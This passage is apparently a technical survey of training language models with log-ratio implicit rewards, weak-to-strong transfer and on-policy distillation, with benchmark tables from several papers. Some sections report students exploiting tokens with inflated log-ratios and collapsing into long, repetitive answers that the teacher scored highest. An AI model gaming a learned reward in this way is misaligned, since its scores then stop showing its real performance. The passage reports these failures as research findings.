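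PRIME keeps a reference model, but the choice of model seems to matter little. Using the current policy instead of the original fine-tuned model led to similar rewards, and avoids running a separate reference model because the policy's probabilities are already available.

### Which weaknesses remain

A log-ratio trained for scoring is still less accurate on complete answers than an explicit reward model. Nikulkov trained both kinds on the same general preference data, along with TCRM, an explicit reward model with two extra terms in its loss. One term pulls the score at every token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

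| Base model | Explicit, whole answer | Explicit, first half | Log-ratio, whole answer | Log-ratio, first half | TCRM, whole answer | TCRM, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 93.6 | 88.9 |

The log-ratio model was far more accurate than the ordinary explicit model on half-finished answers, but 6 to 11 points worse on complete ones. It also stopped improving with size after 4B, while the explicit model kept improving. Models can do well on half-finished answers without the log-ratio form, since TCRM overtook the log-ratio model on them at 14B and 32B without losing accuracy on complete answers.

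The sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found may explain the weakness on complete answers, although Nikulkov did not test this. PRIME reduces the risk by retraining the scorer on the policy's current wording. A GenARM scorer stays fixed while it steers models that may phrase things differently from its training data. The word-level evidence in the GenARM paper is one pair of answers, in which "respect" and "kind" scored high and "ignore" and "cruel" scored low. Nobody has yet reported whether such a scorer also rewards synonyms of the high-scoring words.

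Step scores learned from outcome labels are also still far less accurate than the best scores learned from step labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov reports an average of 43.2 out of 100 for an 8B log-ratio scorer and 44.9 for TCRM with the same base model and data. A process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though it was nine times as large, at 72B.

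## 2026: Training one model on another's log-ratio

Steering a model with a tuned–untuned pair requires running extra models for every token. A developer can avoid this by training the target model once to produce the steered distribution on its own. The pair supplies the reward during that training, as PRIME's scorer does, but the pair's models already exist from an earlier training run.

### Matching the log-ratio on existing answers

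Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, first released in October 2024, start from the same formula as emulated fine-tuning:

π_strong ∝ π_strong,ref × (π_weak,tuned / π_weak,ref)^(1/γ)

A smaller γ gives the small pair more influence. Their method, WSPO, takes existing answers and trains the large model until its own log-ratio, multiplied by γ, equals that of the small pair:

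loss = [γ log(π_strong / π_strong,ref) − log(π_weak,tuned / π_weak,ref)]² / (number of tokens)

If tuning made an answer three times as likely under the small model and γ is 1, the large model should also make it three times as likely. The answers need no labels, and even answers that labellers had rejected worked as training data.

The loss leaves out the normaliser. In the three-word example of emulated fine-tuning, no model can bring the loss to zero, because matching all three ratios exactly would make the large model's probabilities add up to 0.94 instead of 1. The normaliser would cancel if the loss compared two answers to the same prompt, as the distillation loss in the section on failures does.

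In the main test, Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The large model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 39.7% to 49.6%, while applying DPO directly to it with the same preference data gave 39.3%. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. The small model gained far less from its own tuning, rising from 2.4% to 4.0% on Arena-Hard. Transferring the change from a 0.5B model before and after tuning raised the large model to 45.0%, although DPO had not improved the 0.5B model itself.

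The paper offers no firm explanation for this amplification, though the strength of the transfer may account for part of it. In a dialogue experiment, the team set γ to 0.1, which raises the small pair's ratio to the tenth power, and they report that values of γ below 1 worked better than 1. The transfer also has limits, since applying the difference between the pretrained 1.5B model and its chat version raised the pretrained 7B model's score only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

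### The reward inside on-policy distillation

WSPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can't correct new outputs that the large model starts to produce during training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training a student model on answers it writes itself. A teacher model computes the probability of each token in an answer, and the signal for that token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Training therefore promotes tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. This minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher.

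Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, a paper from February, showed that this is the standard reinforcement learning objective in disguise. Adding and subtracting the log-probability under any third model π_ref gives

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = average of log(π_T / π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over answers that the student writes. The first term on the right is the teacher's log-ratio, used as a reward, and the second is a KL penalty with β equal to 1. At this weight the reference model makes no difference, because it cancels out. It starts to matter once the reward has a different weight λ:

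maximise λ × (average of log(π_T / π_ref)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best student then satisfies

log π = λ log π_T + (1 − λ) log π_ref + constant

Decoding-time realignment uses the same formula without training. With λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and with a higher λ it goes beyond the teacher. In the first egg example, the tuned model gives the best answer 53% of the time. A student trained on it with λ = 1.25 would ideally do so 61% of the time.

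To test this, the team trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on programming. They then used each expert as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which also served as the reference. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Four mathematics contests | Three programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Expert (teacher) | 46.0 | 61.2 |
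| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The students with λ = 1.25 beat their teachers by one or two points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning took the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, while its student needed 50 steps of distillation, so the teacher was not simply undertrained. Values of λ between 0 and 1 produced students that fell between the original model and the teacher in both accuracy and answer length.

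At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student was exploiting tokens with excessively high log-ratios. Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose, consistent with the length bias that others had found when using the implicit reward.

### Which earlier model to subtract

When the teacher is larger than the student, developers can choose between two reference models: the student's starting point, or the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. Rearranging the objective makes the difference clearer:

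maximise (λ − 1) × (average of log(π_T / π_ref)) − KL(π ‖ π_T)

The student imitates the teacher and also gets an extra reward based on the log-ratio between the teacher and a reference model. If the reference is the student's starting point, the extra reward reflects all the differences between the teacher and that model, including their size and what they learned in pretraining. If the reference is the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the extra reward reflects only what reinforcement learning changed.

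With the 4B experts as teachers and a 1.7B student, the teacher's earlier checkpoint was consistently a better reference than the student's starting point. But the checkpoint is the larger model to run, and developers don't always publish it. Yang and colleagues could not obtain it for their 30B teacher, so they used the student's starting point. Raising λ to 1.25 still improved that teacher's 1.7B student from 23.1% to 25.4% and its 4B student from 42.6% to 45.3%.

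*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, July 2026) illustrated the problem with a deliberately wrong answer, which claims that water cooled below freezing "changes into steam". The teacher and the student both gave the wrong reasoning a low probability, but the student's was lower. The teacher's log-probability minus the student's was therefore positive, so ordinary distillation promoted the words "into steam". The teacher's log-probability minus that of its own base model was negative, as it should be for a wrong answer.

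OPD² uses this second difference as its main reward. On its own, this reward would push the student to give all its probability to the token with the highest ratio at every position, because the reward doesn't depend on the student. OPD² therefore subtracts the student's average from both this reward and the ordinary signal, and updates a token only where the two results have the same sign. Once the student matches the teacher, the ordinary signal is zero and the updates stop.

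After 100 training steps with OPD², Qwen3-8B's score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 71.6% in non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without a long chain of reasoning. Ordinary distillation reached 65.9%, and the λ = 1.25 method reached 67.8%. In thinking mode, OPD² raised the score only from 73.7% to 75.9%, and ordinary distillation lowered it slightly. Every method made a small Gemma 4 model worse at programming, which it was already good at. Its average score fell from 55.2% to 49.5% with OPD² and to 36.9% with ordinary distillation.

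### Direct-OPD: the same reward with a different anchor

These methods still draw the student towards the teacher, which is a disadvantage if the student is the better model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, also from July, keep the teacher's log-ratio as the reward but penalise the student for moving away from its own starting point π_S:

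maximise the average of log(π_T / π_T,ref) − α · KL(π ‖ π_S)

Here π_T is a small model after reinforcement learning, and π_T,ref is the same model before it. The optimum is

π* ∝ π_S × (π_T / π_T,ref)^(1/α)

This is the ideal distribution of emulated fine-tuning, with α controlling the strength. The small model's absolute probabilities do not appear in it, so gaps in that model's knowledge should not limit the student. The method is called Direct-OPD.

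In exact reinforcement learning, each token would get credit for its own log-ratio and those of all the tokens that follow, since it influences what the student writes next. Direct-OPD simplifies this by crediting each token only with its own log-ratio. The student writes an answer, and at every position the two small models score the student's most likely next tokens. Each token's log-ratio, weighted by the student's probability for it, then determines how far training raises or lowers that probability. Using several candidates instead of only the token the student picked makes the updates less noisy. Limiting them to likely tokens also leaves out those the student would rarely write, for which log-ratios are least reliable.

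If the KL penalty is also applied token by token, the shortcut leads to the steered distribution normalised at every token, so moving the steering into the weights doesn't remove the error this normalisation causes.

The method also has to set α without knowing the scale of the reward, because the β used in the teacher's training can't be determined from the two small models. Feng and colleagues adjust α during training. They raise it by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive, to keep the student from changing too much, and lower it by 1% when the average is negative, so that the student can move away from text that the teacher's training made less likely. They keep α between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to strengths between 2 and 0.4.

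The average log-ratio is negative for text from the small reference model and positive for text from the tuned one. Text with an average of zero therefore falls somewhere between the two models' styles, and the controller tends to keep the student there instead of letting it maximize the reward.

### Small teachers and larger students

The main teacher pair was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved a problem from the AIME mathematics contest.

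| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |

Two of the students were already better than the tuned teacher before training. Ordinary distillation from that teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on the 2024 contest from 56.7% to about 50%, whereas Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. A second teacher pair, with different training data, improved the two students it was tried on by 4.5 to 10.7 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the 4B model's gain of 5.1 points amounts to one or two more problems solved.

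Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with Polaris, which reached a similar score by training the same model with reinforcement learning on 32 A100s for at least a week. The four hours don't include training the teacher, which someone else had already done.

A fairer comparison includes the time spent training the small model. The team trained R1-Distill-1.5B for 1,500 steps, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors, and transferred the change to the 7B model. Training the 7B model directly took about 320 hours. At equal numbers of steps, the transfer gave better results on AIME 2025 than direct training. With Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, training the 1.7B model for 100 steps and transferring the change to the 4B model reached 63.5%, the same as training the 4B model directly. Comparing at equal steps favours the small model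 in one respect, because it may learn most of what it can while the larger model still has more to learn.

### Recovering a reward from reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues call the log-ratio the teacher's implicit reward because they assume the teacher is the optimum of training with a KL penalty. That assumption may not hold for reinforcement learning on mathematics, which often has no such penalty or stops while the model is still changing.

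If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula implies that, at the optimum, training has made every right answer to a problem more likely by the same factor and every wrong one less likely by the same factor. For example, if the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and the tuned model solves it half the time, the factors are 5 and 0.56, and the log-ratios are 1.61 and −0.59. An elegant proof and a clumsy one that reach the same result would have the same log-ratio. Anyone with the two models can check this by sampling several right answers to one problem. If their log-ratios vary widely, training has also changed things the reward does not measure, such as length or style.

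Without a KL penalty, the objective has no single optimum, since any model that always answers correctly gets the full reward. The algorithm and the number of steps determine which correct answers become more likely, and by how much.

The mathematics of the transfer still holds, because every tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio. But the student then learns from everything the teacher's training changed, useful or not.

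The 1.5B run provides some evidence that a teacher can be useful before it finishes training. The team transferred checkpoints from steps 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500. The first gave a weaker result, but the other four all beat training the 7B model directly for a comparable time. Stopping early may only shrink the log-ratio, in which case a smaller α would make up for it. Feng and colleagues think instead that different checkpoints contain different changes, but accuracy after the transfer can't show which explanation is right.

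The teacher's reinforcement learning does matter. In May, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, compared ways of using a limited set of problems with checkable answers to improve a 1.7B model. Reinforcement learning directly on that model brought it to 75.9% on the MATH benchmark. Using the problems for reinforcement learning on an 8B teacher, then distilling that teacher into the 1.7B model, brought it to 79.3%. Without reinforcement learning on the teacher, distillation gave only 71.5% from the 8B teacher and 72.8% from a 14B one. The order was the same with Llama models, where distilling a 70B teacher without reinforcement learning gave 55.4%, direct reinforcement learning gave 59.8%, and distilling a teacher trained with reinforcement learning gave 62.1%.

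These experiments used ordinary distillation, so they concern the teacher's whole distribution, not the log-ratio alone. Sang and colleagues also found that the student had to start close enough to the teacher, because otherwise a few tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability dominate the updates. Training the student on the teacher's answers first added 1.7 points.

### Where the teacher's signal fails

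Direct-OPD doesn't require the student to resemble the teacher in this way. When the models came from different families, the student's most likely tokens overlapped little with the teacher's throughout training, but accuracy still rose. However, the student must produce text on which the difference between the two small models is meaningful. If α is too low, the student drifts into text to which both small models assign low probability, where their log-ratio can be large but meaningless.

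Long answers cause similar trouble. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on answers of up to 2,000 or up to 6,000 tokens. Training on the longer answers moved the student further towards the tuned teacher, but it scored 45.6% on the AIME problems, compared with 48.8% after training on the shorter ones. This is probably because the later parts of a long solution are too unlike anything the small models would write. Even after training on the shorter answers, the student's preferences on 64 long solutions had shifted towards the tuned teacher's over some 16,000 tokens.

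The best fixed α differed between teacher-student pairs, and in some settings the run with the higher average reward had lower test accuracy. A developer therefore can't choose α by watching the reward and needs to measure accuracy on some problems with known answers.

### Other kinds of model pair

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, which also appeared in July, trains the student towards a steered distribution built from a frozen copy of the student and a smaller pair. At equal strength, this is the target that Direct-OPD's shortcut approaches. The paper differs mainly in the pairs it tries. Yu and colleagues used a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning, two untuned models of different sizes, and a single 4B model given either a correct or a wrong hint about the problem. The student was Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode.

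| Source of the signal | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary distillation from the 4B expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 4B expert minus 4B before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B with correct hint minus 4B with wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The 4B expert scored 48.8% and 61.5%, so its student overtook it in mathematics and came close in programming. Training on mathematics alone also raised the student's score on graduate-level science questions from 38.9% to 56.5%, two points more than ordinary distillation.

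Log-ratios from pairs that differed in size or in hints also improved the student, although neither difference comes from training on a reward. A log-ratio can therefore be a useful training signal without being a reward, so a student's improvement is weak evidence for the reward interpretation. In mathematics, however, the pair from reinforcement learning helped far more than the other two pairs.

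When the strength was too low, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation, and when it was too high, accuracy fell on most benchmarks.

### Evidence against extrapolation

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports much worse results for going beyond the teacher. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the λ = 1.25 method on four models, using a version of each model trained with reinforcement learning as its teacher. They compared it with their own method, RIDE, which extrapolates hidden representations instead of probabilities. For every layer and token, RIDE takes the difference between the teacher's representation and that of the model before reinforcement learning, then trains the student towards a point slightly beyond the teacher in that direction. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of contest problems.

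| Model | Before | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | λ = 1.25 | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

Students trained with λ = 1.25 fell short of their teachers every time, and in three cases they ended no better than they had begun. Li and colleagues blame noise. A common form of on-policy distillation judges each position by the single token that the student happened to pick. With a weight λ, the variance of that signal contains the term

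(λ − 1)² × (variance of the teacher's log-ratio)

This remains even when the student matches the teacher. The measured total variance was 12.6 times as high at λ = 2 as at λ = 1.

Noise may well explain the poor results at λ = 2, but it is a doubtful explanation for those at 1.25. The variance also has a negative term, and they found that the total variance is lowest near λ = 1.14. Because the variance is quadratic in λ, it must be slightly lower at 1.25 than at 1. Ordinary distillation also left three of the four students worse than before, so the setup was poorly suited to this form of training at any λ.

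Two other differences may explain why these results differ from February's. In the earlier experiments, reinforcement learning had raised the mathematics teacher's score by 30 points, so there was a large change to extrapolate. Here it had raised the scores of three of the four teachers by no more than 6 points. The new runs also lasted 500 steps, whereas the February student had needed only 50. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the run with λ = 1.25 peaked within 150 steps and then declined.

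RIDE matched or slightly beat every teacher, although on three of the four models its lead was within the normal variation between runs. RIDE can't replace a log-ratio in weak-to-strong training, because the student and teacher must share an architecture for their representations to be comparable.

### Rewarding text that the teacher would not write

Training can collapse even at λ = 1, where the student only imitates the teacher. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) compare a successful run with one that collapsed. They treat the teacher's log-probability as the reward and add an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference model.

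In the successful run, JustRL-1.5B taught the model it had been trained from. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1% by making right answers easier to sample, but the student solved no new problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, it found a valid solution to 73 problems before distillation and 65 after, and all 65 were among the original 73.

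In the other run, Qwen3-4B taught a pretrained 1.7B model. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the 8,192-token limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers rarely reached the limit and were never severely repetitive. Yet before training began, the teacher had scored the long, repetitive answers highest. Once a text has repeated itself several times, another repetition is probably likely under almost any language model, including one that would never start the loop.

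The loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run, so it gave no sign of the problem. Leaving out every answer that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this discarded about 90% of the answers. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. Cui and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to write good answers is a poor guide to how well it scores a student's. The same caution applies when a tuned–untuned pair scores a different model's text.

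### Judging tokens by what the student can do with them

A teacher can also recommend a token from which only the teacher would succeed, like the opening A in the tree with four answers. *When to Follow the Teacher* (October 2026) weights each token the teacher suggests by its effect on the student's expected reward. A suggestion that would lower this reward gets a negative weight, however high a probability the teacher assigns it. Measuring the effect directly would require sampling new continuations from the student after every suggestion, so the method works it out indirectly.

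In November, *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) used the student's own log-ratio, which compares the student in each round with its fixed base model. Alone, this signal would only push the student further in the direction it had already moved, as in an ideal round of DICE. The method therefore uses a separate teacher to select which changes to reinforce.
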